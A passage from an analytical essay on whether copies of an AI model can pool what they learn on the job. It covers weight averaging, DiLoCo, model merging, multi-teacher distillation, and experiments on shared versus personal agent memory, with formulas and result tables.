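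Patel didn't answer the warning in the interview, which moved on to whether AI will succeed humanity. But a developer can keep the old weights, test the merged model before releasing it, and go back if something is wrong, whereas a company can't restore its staff to an earlier state. Going back only helps if someone notices the fault, however. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances may go undetected in every test, and after the release every copy has it. Careful testing also slows the sharing and adds to the work of integration.

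Sutton also doubts that present training methods generalize well. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, finds a solution to the problems a network has seen. In his view, nothing in it favors solutions that also work on new problems, and training on new material often damages old skills. Patel countered that language models once failed at basic math and now solve Math Olympiad problems of many kinds. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what the models had already seen, and that when models do generalize well, researchers have kept adjusting them until they did. Developers who pool experience could make such adjustments too, but if each new batch of lessons needs its own, pooling will depend on a lot of human research.

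### What the millionth copy adds

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel himself expects each of the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from deployment and the next thousand to learn less. He asks whether the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies, in which case each equal improvement would require more additional copies than the last.

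A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each copy has a chance $p_i$ of running into lesson $i$, independently of the others. The expected number of different lessons that $n$ copies find is

$$L(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

If we rank the lessons from most to least common, and the chance of the $i$-th lesson is proportional to $i^{-s}$ with $s$ above 1, then $L(n)$ grows roughly as $n^{1/s}$. At $s = 2$, a million copies learn about 32 times as many lessons as a thousand copies. At $s = 1.1$, where rare lessons are far more plentiful, they learn more than 500 times as many.

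A commenter on Patel's essay argued, in effect, that many jobs are like the second case. The commenter granted that consulting might not have a very long tail of rare situations, but said that AI research and physical jobs do. Even the billionth copy of a researcher would then see important things that the others hadn't. Rare cases can also matter more than their frequency suggests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of medicine, where safety-critical errors matter most in unusual cases. But a lesson that only one copy in a million needs will usually help only about one copy in a million next time, so it has to be very valuable to justify the work of checking and merging it.

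Human firms face diminishing returns too. By the rule of thumb from aircraft factories, cumulative output must double for each further 20 percent saving. Even if AI learning followed a curve of the same shape, a developer with a million copies could move along it much faster than any factory, which would be a large advantage.

### Systems that stiffen as they adapt

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that adapting to one context tends to make a system more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He calls this rot. *Why Does Software Rot?* lists software, product designs and brains as examples. *More Than Death, Fear Decay* adds firms, empires, legal systems and machine learning systems. He says that machine learning systems trained in one domain are usually harder to train in a very different one.

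Hanson explains this by separating a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without changing the rest, like the articles on a news site, and architecture is everything else. The architecture becomes harder to change as people add more content that depends on it.

If Hanson is right, copying doesn't help, because an exact copy of an inflexible mind is equally inflexible. In his book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of emulated human minds, he guessed that each mind would become fragile after a few subjective centuries and need to be replaced by copies of newly scanned young humans.

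Recent evidence on firms fits part of his argument. *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things* (2026) finds that employee reviews of older companies mention rules and excessive meetings more often. It argues that existing rules make it slower and less productive to take up a new kind of business, so older firms grow more slowly when a technology demands a large change of style. Routines helped Levitt's car plant keep what it had learned, but on this account accumulated rules also make a firm harder to change. The link between age and rules is only a correlation, though, and old firms differ from young ones in many other ways.

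Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, offers Linux as a counterexample. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, began as a tool for one type of personal computer. By 2015 it had grown to more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He credits testing and modularity (dividing the code into parts that programmers can work on separately). If a phone has no sound, for example, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines. He says Hanson's hypothesis implies that heavily updated software should age faster than rarely updated software, but he believes the opposite happens. He expects older AIs to be better at most things than younger ones.

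Hanson answered that systems like these last because their core architecture suits a stable problem and therefore doesn't change. When a problem needs a different architecture, people start from scratch. In a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he still argued that refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) only delays the decline. His answer makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any system that lasts can be said to have an architecture that suited its problem.

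Neither side's examples settle the matter for neural networks. Lemire's main defense is modularity, but a network's knowledge is spread across its weights, so a developer can't replace one part of it as easily as they could replace a sound driver. A commenter on Hanson's post argued, however, that networks have little fixed architecture to outgrow. Networks can also keep working as they change in small steps, while most half-finished changes to a program break it. Experiments on whether networks lose the ability to learn are better evidence than the history of Linux.

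Copying also offers a partial remedy, much like the one in Hanson's book. A developer can keep an early version of a model and return to it when the current one becomes rigid. The early version would lack everything the model had learned since, but the developer could train it on the saved records. An organization of copies might then deal with rot mainly by retraining, without losing its knowledge. Hanson suspects some burden of this kind is unavoidable. The one clear exception he finds to rot is generalist species, which stay adaptable over eons, and he thinks keeping them that way has probably required a large and continuing evolutionary sacrifice.

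### A gradual arrival

Patel's doubts are mostly about speed. He expects billions of humanlike AIs that can copy and merge what they learn "in the next decade or two". But in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compares continual learning with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its context. GPT-3 showed how powerful in-context learning was in 2020, and researchers are still improving it. Patel expected that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

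Gradual progress on continual learning would also make it harder for one company to pull far ahead. If a complete solution appeared suddenly, the first company to have it could deploy more copies, learn more from them and win still more customers. Patel instead expects one company to find a partial method and its competitors to work out how it functions and improve on it. He points out that earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, did little to reduce competition. That record may be a poor guide, because chat data never taught models whole jobs the way continual learning might.

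The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel is too pessimistic about the near term. In a reply to the June 2025 essay, he agreed that nobody had solved continual learning, but argued that current models could transform the economy without it, as people built around what the models can do. He also disputed the saxophone comparison. A developer can give the next student up to a million tokens of notes, build tools for her, and send in the same student in the same mental state as many times as it wants. No human firm can reset a worker like this. Doing so would let a company try two sets of instructions on exactly the same worker, without any merging.

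Mowshowitz also thinks that people forget how much time and money it takes to train humans. An American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and a residency, and in many jobs a new employee loses the company money for years. A company that invested as much in teaching an AI one job could copy the result. Patel had given even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that it would by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research.

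Human organizations already do much of what Mowshowitz recommends. When Claude Code undoes an improvement because it has lost the reason for it, he suggests explaining the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for one another. Someone still has to write and update these comments, and the next reader has to understand them. He could be right that AI will transform the economy this way, even if many of the limits on organizational learning remain.

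### Where the two sides part

The disagreement leaves six questions that evidence can help answer:

1. Do separate lessons add up when copies have spent weeks on different jobs before sharing them?
2. Do they carry over? Hayek's argument suggests that many lessons will hold only where and when a copy learned them.
3. Do they last when the model trains on new ones? Hanson would also expect accumulated learning to make new learning harder.
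4. Do copies still understand one another after they have learned different things?
5. Does variety survive when developers merge the copies or train them all on the same records?
6. Is pooling worth its cost? The developer has to collect, check and combine the lessons, within whatever limits customers and the law place on their data. If Patel is right about diminishing returns, each additional copy's lessons will be worth less, while checking them for the corruption that Sutton fears may cost as much as before.

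## What happens when copies average or merge their weights

How well separate copies can combine what they have learned depends largely on how long they train apart. If they average their weights after every training step, they learn exactly what one model would have learned from the same examples. Averaging after hundreds of steps has come close to this in tests so far. Merging models only once, after each has finished training, is less reliable, and several developers now train one model to imitate several specialist models instead.

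### Averaging at every step

A model learns in steps. At each one it processes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose $K$ copies with the same weights $W$ each process $b$ examples and compute gradients $g_1, \dots, g_K$. The average is

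$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(W) = \frac{1}{Kb}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla \ell_{k,i}(W)$$

where $\ell_{k,i}$ is the error on copy $k$'s $i$-th example. The right-hand side is the gradient that a single model would compute from all $Kb$ examples at once, so dividing the work among copies loses nothing. It also gains nothing over one model with a larger batch, and larger batches bring diminishing returns.

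The reason is noise. A small batch gives a rough estimate of the direction that would help on the task as a whole, and the variance of the estimate falls in proportion to the batch size. Once the estimate is nearly right, more examples hardly improve it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that most training runs fit a simple trade-off:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

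Here $S$ is the number of steps the model takes to reach a given level of performance, and $E$ is the number of examples it processes on the way. $S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps that could get there, however large the batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the fewest examples, however small the batches. Since $E = BS$ for batches of size $B$, the equation can be solved for each quantity:

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right), \qquad B_{\text{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

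Suppose $S_{\min}$ is 10,000 and $E_{\min}$ is 10 million, which makes the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$ 1,000, and each copy contributes 10 examples to every batch. A hundred copies make a batch of 1,000 and need 20,000 steps and 20 million examples. With a hundred times as many copies, the batch is 100,000 and training takes 10,100 steps, so the firm finishes in about half the time but uses 1.01 billion examples, about fifty times as many as before.

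The critical batch size varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured it at about 20 images for a simple network that compresses pictures of house numbers, and put it at 10 million or more observations for a system that plays the team game Dota 2. They expect harder tasks to support larger batches because the examples have less in common. That helps Hinton's argument, since a whole firm's work is also varied.

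Later measurements put the limit for language models quite high. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) resumed training two models from saved versions at different points, using a range of batch sizes each time. The critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models, which had one billion and seven billion weights. McCandlish and colleagues' shortcut, which estimates the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

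The 2018 trade-off also fails under a training schedule that many developers now use, which keeps the learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) constant for most of the run. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that small batches needed less data to reach a modest target, as the older formula predicts, but larger batches needed less to reach a more demanding one. The batch size that needs the least data therefore grows as the model improves, so the example above may exaggerate the waste late in training. But their replacement formula still has a minimum number of steps, which no amount of data can reduce.

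Reinforcement learning is closer to what copies would do at work. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model on contest mathematics, with eight attempts at each problem. When they raised the batch size from 128 problems to 1,024, the model still needed 122,880 attempts to reach the target score, but the number of updates fell from 120 to 15. With 2,048 or 4,096 problems in a batch, it needed 1.6 times as many attempts. If each copy made one attempt per update, returns on this task would start to diminish somewhere between about 8,000 and 16,000 copies. These figures are approximate because the researchers checked the scores only at intervals. Larger batches may also improve the final result, since *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with them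 learned more slowly at first but reached a higher final level.

For copies at work, the number of updates may matter more than the amount of data, because each update has to wait until the copies finish the jobs that supply its data. If a job took a week, 15 updates would take 15 weeks, however many copies took part. The commenter who imagined ten thousand slow learners overtaking one person left out this wait. A developer could avoid it by updating the model many times on a single week's records. But those records show how an earlier version of the model behaved, so they become a poorer guide as the model changes.

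These trade-offs apply to copies that face the same mix of tasks. McCandlish and colleagues assume that every example is drawn independently from one distribution, so an additional copy only makes the estimate of a shared gradient direction more precise. When copies do different jobs, averaging at every step still gives the same result as training one model on all the jobs together. But the additional copies then provide new information as well as precision, a benefit the trade-offs don't include, and their gradients may conflict.

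### Averaging after hundreds of steps

Copies that average at every step typically have to exchange data every few hundred milliseconds. That is practical inside a data center, but copies at different firms would have to work alone for much longer. In 2017 McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging for a similar situation, in which phones learn from data that stays on the device. Each phone takes many steps by itself before a server averages the results. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that federated averaging reduces to ordinary gradient averaging if every device takes one step with the same batch size. After the first step the two methods differ, because each copy computes its next gradient from weights that the others don't have.

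Averaging can give a poor result even with only one weight, $w$. Suppose one copy's job has the error $9w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$, and another's has the error $(w - 10)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 10$. A model trained on both jobs would settle at $w = 1$, where the total error is 90. But if each copy trains alone until it finishes, they end at 0 and 10, a movement toward separate solutions that researchers call drift. The average is 5, where the total error is 250, and another round would give the same result. The finished weights show where each copy ended up but not how much its error would rise if the weight changed. Gradients reflect both, which is why frequent averaging works better.

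The closest test of Hinton's proposal is DiLoCo (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a variant of federated averaging from Google DeepMind. Eight workers started from the same partly trained 150-million-weight model, and each took 500 steps on its own share of a large collection of web text. The system then averaged the changes, gave every worker the updated model and repeated the cycle 128 times. The researchers measured perplexity, where a value of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

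| Training method | Data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| One model with batches eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, averaging every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One model taking eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The eight workers achieved about 80 percent of the improvement that one model got by training on the same amount of data for eight times as long. They also beat a single model trained with larger batches, which is equivalent to averaging at every step. Sharing doesn't fully explain that advantage. Plain averaging, which Hinton describes, performed poorly, so Douillard and colleagues used a rule with momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one. The same rule improved even a single worker training alone. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) finds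 that, in a simplified mathematical version of the method, several workers produce noisier updates than one worker with the same total batch size. Dividing the work is therefore useful mainly because it saves time and communication.

Exchanging changes less often did only modest harm. Workers that exchanged them every 1,000 steps ended with a perplexity 2.9 percent higher than workers that exchanged them every 50 steps. Perplexity also rose by only 2.1 percent when each worker had a 50 percent chance of missing any given exchange.

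However, the gains from more workers shrank quickly. Going from one worker to eight lowered perplexity by 1.21, and going from eight to 64 lowered it by only another 0.06. Patel expects similar diminishing returns from AI consultants on a larger scale, although he attributes them to running out of new things to learn. Here the averaging itself may be part of the cause, as Douillard and colleagues suggest that combining many workers' changes is like using too large a batch.

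They also tested workers with different data by sorting the text into clusters of similar documents and giving each worker its own cluster. Workers with random shares of the text learned faster at first, but the final results were nearly the same, at 15.08 for random shares and 15.02 for clusters. Each worker processed about 262 million tokens between exchanges. A support-desk copy reading 100,000 tokens a day would need about seven years to read that much.

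This result is encouraging, but the workers differed much less than employees do. They were all learning to predict web text, and what one worker learns from a cluster about cooking seldom contradicts what another learns from a cluster about football. Employees' lessons can conflict more directly, because the date format that one customer uses can be wrong for the next.

Later versions have worked with much larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, lets each worker send its results when it is ready, so none has to wait for the slowest. Eight workers matched ordinary training for models of two, five and nine billion weights. In a longer run with a five-billion-weight model, the average score on text tests was 69.8, against 70.1 for ordinary training. These experiments tested simulated breakdowns and machines of different speeds, but did not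 vary the kind of work each copy did. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) describes other successors. MuLoCo changes how each worker learns on its own, and IsoLoCo makes the averaged change more even across directions before applying it.

In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) made the workers' data differ more by giving each worker its own language. The machines also ran at different speeds, so the fastest of the five supplied 58 percent of the updates, and changes from the slow ones arrived out of date. Their method finished with a training loss of 7.91 with separate languages, compared with 7.35 when every worker had similar data. This is weak evidence about capable models, because a loss of 7.35 corresponds to a perplexity of more than 1,500, which means the tiny model had barely learned to predict text. Still, it suggests that the near-equal results in Douillard's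 experiment may not hold when workers' data differ more.

Their correction for conflicting updates compares each block of an incoming change with the direction in which the shared model has recently been moving, and shrinks any part that points the opposite way. This reduced the loss, but it could also weaken something true that only a slow worker had learned, because the workers that report most often have the most influence on the shared direction.

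### Merging finished models

Merging is the extreme case, because the copies combine only once. Developers usually work with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and the weights it started from, $\tau_k = W_k - W$. They combine several of these as

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tau_k$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/K$ gives the plain average, and setting $\lambda = 1$ adds all the changes together.

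Suppose 10,000 copies each learn something different, and each stores its lesson by moving a different weight by 1. Averaging the copies moves each of those weights by only 0.0001, which is probably too little to preserve any of the lessons in practice. Adding the changes instead keeps every lesson at full strength. But if two copies move the same weight in opposite directions, perhaps because one copy's customers write dates with the day first and the other's write the month first, the changes cancel and both lessons are lost.

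Adding the changes also goes wrong when the copies agree. If all 10,000 learn the same lesson by moving one weight by 1, adding moves it by 10,000, while averaging moves it by the correct amount, 1. The best rule therefore depends on how much the lessons overlap, and real copies would learn some things in common and others separately.

Some newer methods handle each weight separately. One of them, TIES, drops the smallest changes, then chooses a direction for each weight by a vote in which larger changes count for more. It averages only the changes in that direction. The table shows how far the toy weights would move under each rule.

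| What the 10,000 copies learned | Plain average | Sum | Vote, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moves a different weight by 1 | 0.0001 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| All move the same weight by 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 6,000 move a weight by 1 and 4,000 move it by −1 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1 |

Voting handles separate lessons and shared lessons correctly, but when the copies disagree, it gives the majority's answer to the 4,000 copies that had learned the opposite. No single value for that weight can suit both groups. A model trained on records from both could learn which date format goes with which customer, but here the task vectors contain only the two conflicting answers. Merging saves the developer from handling the records, but one drawback is that the merged model can't learn this distinction.

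In real networks, a lesson usually changes many weights, and each weight contributes to many lessons. Merging works as well as it does partly because the models share a starting point. Two networks that start from different random weights can store the same skill in different places, so an average would mix unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from a common base often stay in the same "basin", a region where a blend of two good sets of weights is also good. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes merging as effective inside a shared basin but says the gains on large language models are less reliable.

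*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how the results change with the number of models. Across several architectures and four merging methods, including the plain average and TIES, it found that most of the gains came early and fell roughly as $1/k$ with the number of models $k$. In its simplest form, such a law would be

$$L(k) \approx L_{\text{floor}} + \frac{A}{k}$$

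where $L(k)$ is the merged model's error and $A$ is a constant. Going from one model to ten would remove 90 percent of the error above the floor. The next 9,990 models could remove only the last tenth. Larger base models have a lower floor, which fits Douillard and colleagues' expectation that averaging causes less interference in bigger networks. A firm with ten specialists to combine should find this law encouraging. For a firm that hopes to learn from ten thousand copies, it suggests that merging would waste most of what they found.

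### Teaching one model from several specialists

Recent technical reports describe a more elaborate approach, in which the developer trains separate teacher models that specialize in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distills them into one student. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 both combine teachers this way, and DeepSeek-V4 uses more than ten. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and long tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

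The method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. It writes an answer to a prompt, and the system sends the answer to the specialist in that subject. At each position in the answer, the specialist calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's by reducing

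$$D = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. The sum is zero when the two agree, and it is large when the student favors tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Some systems use the whole vocabulary, as in this formula. Motif 3 saves computation by using only the teacher's probability for the token that the student actually wrote.

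*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* explains why training the student only on answers that the specialists wrote falls short. Once the student makes a mistake, it is in a situation that those answers may not cover, and later mistakes make this worse. Feedback on its own attempts teaches it what to do from there, as a good apprenticeship does for a worker whose mistakes a manual doesn't cover.

This is surprising because Hinton presented imitation as the slow and painful method for machines that can't share weights, and these specialists often can. The five in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), for example, all come from the same base model, so their weights can be merged and they can also be distilled token by token. The system uses both methods. *Branch and Consolidate* merges specialists only to give the student a better starting point, and then relies on distillation. If averaging alone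 preserved all of the specialists' knowledge, these developers would have little reason to add a second stage that takes more compute. Still, imitation conveys much more information between models than between people, since a student can receive thousands of probabilities for every token it writes.

The student doesn't necessarily end up as good as its teachers. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested the method on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. A student with several teachers did no better than one that learned only from the best teacher, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The feedback on following instructions varied several times more than the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the student's updates. Rescaling the feedback from each subject helped, mainly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following teacher. Fixed settings worked about as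 well if they were close to the measured ones. Someone therefore has to decide or measure how much each teacher should count. Distillation from new teachers can also weaken skills the student already had. NVIDIA tries to prevent this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as one of the teachers.

This is the closest existing thing to the "hive mind" that Beren Millidge suggested. But the developer of Solar Open 2 chose its twelve subjects in advance, trained each specialist on tasks with answers that a computer could check, and knows which specialist should teach each prompt. Each teacher has 250 billion weights. The accelerators can't hold all the teachers at once, so the system keeps one loaded and swaps in the others from ordinary memory as needed. Both the swapping and the choice of teacher would be much harder with ten thousand teachers, each with slightly different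 habits learned in a slightly different job.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) instead combines parts that different owners train on their own private data. It is meant for organizations, such as those in regulated industries, that want a model to benefit from their records but can't let the records leave their control. It is also meant to let the system choose which sources to use for a particular user, and to remove a source when the right to use its data expires. A merged model can't easily do this, because it has no separate piece for each contributor.

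In the toy case, separate parts would let each copy keep its own version of the disputed weight, so opposite lessons wouldn't cancel. But the model gets larger with each contributor and needs a way to pick the right parts for each question. A lesson also stays in the part that learned it and helps elsewhere only if the system uses that part, so the result is more like a company with departments than one mind that has learned every job.

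### Which form of Hinton's claim holds

Hinton's claim is exactly right for copies that average their weights at every step, but this is more like training one model quickly than like a workforce sharing its experience. For agents that study separately and then combine their changes, DiLoCo supports a more limited version of the claim. Eight copies started from the same weights, practiced the same kind of task and combined their changes every 500 steps. They learned most of what one model learned from the same amount of data, in an eighth of the time. However, they needed a better rule than plain averaging, and 64 copies did hardly any better than eight, which is a bad sign for Hinton's example of several thousand agents.

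Patel's argument needs more than this, because the copies he describes learn different jobs, and the combined model has to do each job about as well as the copy that learned it. Distillation has come closest, combining about a dozen specialists that the developer planned from the start. Even then, the student model can miss much of what one of the specialists learned.

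## Whether one copy's lessons hold in another copy's work

Even perfectly combined lessons help only if they suit the copies that receive them. Several experiments from 2026 test how far lessons carry over. In most of them, agents share memory as text, so researchers can read a lesson that failed and work out why.

### How a correct lesson goes wrong elsewhere

One reason a lesson can fail in another copy's work is that it depends on a condition the first copy never saw vary. *FedWorld* (Hou, 2026) gives the example of customer support agents for retailers. Cancelling an order after shipment leads to a refund at one shop and store credit at another. An agent that has only worked at the first shop learns that cancelling gives a refund. Nothing in its experience shows that this depends on the shop's policy, and another year there wouldn't help. If most copies work at shops that give refunds,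 the majority's rule will overwrite the correct one at the shops that don't.

People also want different things. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) mentions one expert who favors enumeration and another who avoids it. An agent working for either expert learns a correct lesson, but learning more about good writing wouldn't reconcile the two lessons. A shared rule would have to specify whom the work is for.

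A third cause is that a single experience rarely shows which of its details led to the result. In *FederatedSkill*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) described a case in which agents drew up factory production plans. The task gave the overdue work and the first period's demand as one total, so the agent had to subtract that demand to find the overdue work. An agent running Qwen3.6-Plus saved this as a rule to subtract the demand for week 4. Its experience so far fitted both that rule and the general one, which was to subtract the first period's demand, whichever week that was. Two rounds later, another version of the task led it to adopt the general rule. An agent running a different model, Kimi K2.5, then used the corrected rule to complete a plan. A similar agent, learning alone, had failed the same task because it counted the demand twice.

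This is the causal ambiguity that Szulanski found in companies. Here the fix was easy because the agent had stored the rule as a line of text with "week 4" in it rather than as a change to its weights.

Comparing copies that work in different places can reveal a hidden condition on which a lesson depends. If two agents work at shops with different policies, it takes the experience of both to show that policy matters. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, make this argument for collecting experience from many users. When the same skill works for some users and fails for others, the contrast helps to show the skill's limits. Such differences make pooling risky, but a developer needs to learn from them.

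### What thirty people taught their agents

Wang and colleagues measured how much of what people want from an agent is personal. They recruited 15 doctoral students in computer science to produce abstracts for published papers, and 15 people with experience in data analysis to produce charts. Each person completed 20 tasks with an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B. Participants could comment on the agent's work, edit it directly or change its plan. For each type of task, five people had agents that saved notes after every task, five had agents that updated an adapter, and five had agents that didn't learn.

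During each task, a language model turned the person's corrections into a checklist, which the person could edit. The researchers then scored the agent's first attempt, made before it received any help on that task, against the final checklist. They also tested the trained agents on 30 new tasks. The table gives the percentage of criteria each agent met, without and then with adaptation.

| How the agent learned | Work | The 20 original tasks | 30 new tasks |
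|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Abstracts | 81.7 → 85.4 | 90.2 → 93.5 |
| Notes | Charts | 77.0 → 86.9 | 89.9 → 92.1 |
| Adapter | Abstracts | 82.8 → 86.5 | 88.0 → 93.0 |
| Adapter | Charts | 69.0 → 81.1 | 86.2 → 91.2 |

On the original tasks, what the agents learned closed about half of the gap between the unadapted agent's work and the version the person finally accepted. For abstracts, the agents picked up more than 70 percent of what people taught them about terminology and surface form, but only a little over 40 percent of what they were taught about how specific to be and how to frame the problem.

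Much of the teaching came through people's actions. In a separate comparison, agents gained 1.1 points on abstracts and 1.6 on charts when their notes drew only on people's messages, and 4.1 and 9.2 points when the notes also drew on edits and other actions. Hinton's case for sharing weights rests partly on skills that people can't explain, but here the notes and the adapters captured largely similar kinds of expertise.

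The researchers then counted a criterion as shared if more than 60 percent of the other users' checklists for the same task covered it, and as personal otherwise. Of the criteria for abstracts, 67.9 percent were shared, as were 70.7 percent of those for charts. Agents that had adapted to one person improved on both kinds, but more on the personal ones. For abstracts, they gained 6.2 to 9.4 points on personal criteria and at most 1.9 on shared ones. For charts, they gained 13.8 to 19.6 points on personal criteria and 6.1 to 8.8 on shared ones.

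Wang and colleagues tried three ways to build a single agent for all users. In the first, a language model merged the notes drawn from different users' sessions into one set. In the second, they trained one adapter on everyone's data. In the third, they trained adapters separately and then averaged them. The table shows the change in percentage points from the unadapted agent.

| Method | Abstracts: shared | Abstracts: personal | Abstracts: overall | Charts: shared | Charts: personal | Charts: overall |
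|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged notes | −4.4 | +1.3 | −2.7 | +2.9 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
| Pooled training | −4.7 | +3.5 | −2.3 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| Averaged adapters | 0.0 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +3.6 | +1.8 | +3.1 |

All three methods helped with charts, but two made abstracts worse. Each combination gained less than agents that had adapted to one person by the same method, which improved by 2.2 to 5.0 points on new tasks. The comparison is loose, because the single-user agents worked with different people and received feedback on their latest attempts. The combined agents learned offline from sessions with agents that hadn't been learning, so the feedback addressed mistakes that a learning agent might already have stopped making.

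On abstracts, the combined agents improved on personal criteria and got worse on the standards that most people shared. If conflicting tastes were the main obstacle, they should have done worst on the personal criteria. Wang and colleagues point out that the original agent already wrote well and so had little room to improve, which could explain a small gain but not a loss. Perhaps the added lessons distracted the agent from standards it had already been meeting. If so, averaging might do less damage because it shrinks any change that only one adapter contains. The data can't settle this, because it came from only five people in each domain and the researchers give no significance tests for the combined agents.

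### Sharing procedures but not preferences

A developer could try to separate lessons that copies should share from those they shouldn't. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* with a text memory called ShareMem. Each agent keeps its user's preferences in a private store. It also writes down procedures that worked, leaving out the user's choices and noting which preferences the next agent should look up. A second step compares these procedures with a shared pool and updates the pool by adding, replacing or removing entries. On a new task, the agent can read up to five procedures, from its own work or from the pool, and can search its user's preferences as it works.

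The researchers tested the system on web navigation (Mind2Web), personal services such as food delivery and travel (VitaBench 2.0), and programming under a user's coding rules (MemoryCode). These results are for Qwen 3.6-27B, one of four models they used. Mind2Web scores are the percentage of correct steps, VitaBench scores are the percentage of completed tasks, and MemoryCode scores are points out of 100. The Mind2Web test had no preferences to look up.

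| What the agent could read | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 36.9 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Its user's preferences | – | 26.9 | 59.8 |
| Also procedures from its own work | 43.1 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Also other users' procedures (ShareMem) | 47.2 | 29.1 | 69.3 |
| Also other users' preferences | – | 25.9 | 67.4 |

Other users' procedures improved these scores for every model. Compared with an agent's own memory, they added 2.35 to 4.10 points on Mind2Web, 1.25 to 2.46 on VitaBench, and 0.16 to 2.91 on MemoryCode. Where preferences mattered, though, knowing the user helped far more than learning from other users. On VitaBench, preferences alone added about 20 points to Qwen's score.

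The Mind2Web result also comes from a setup that favors sharing. Hu and colleagues assigned the demonstrations to 20 simulated users so that no user had experience with the websites in their own test. When they reassigned the same demonstrations to give users relevant experience for about half of their tasks, Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When users had relevant experience for nearly all of their tasks, sharing no longer helped (−0.13 points).

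For a firm, pooling would therefore help most when it puts a copy on unfamiliar work, much as good training helps a new employee. It would help less with a thousand copies that already do the same job. Patel expects later copies to add less because they find fewer new lessons. Hu's result also implies that even a lesson new to the pool's owner can be worth little to a copy with its own experience.

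Hu and colleagues ran the programming test on three groups of 20 users. After the two rounds of editing, the groups' shared pools of general knowledge held 40, 17 and 1 entries. A version that kept adding entries without revising old ones ended with more than 460 in each group and scored lower in all three. The group with the single shared entry had the highest ShareMem score. Its agents also had their own procedures and their users' rules, so the score wasn't due to that entry alone, but it seems that little of what these users taught their agents about programming needed to be shared.

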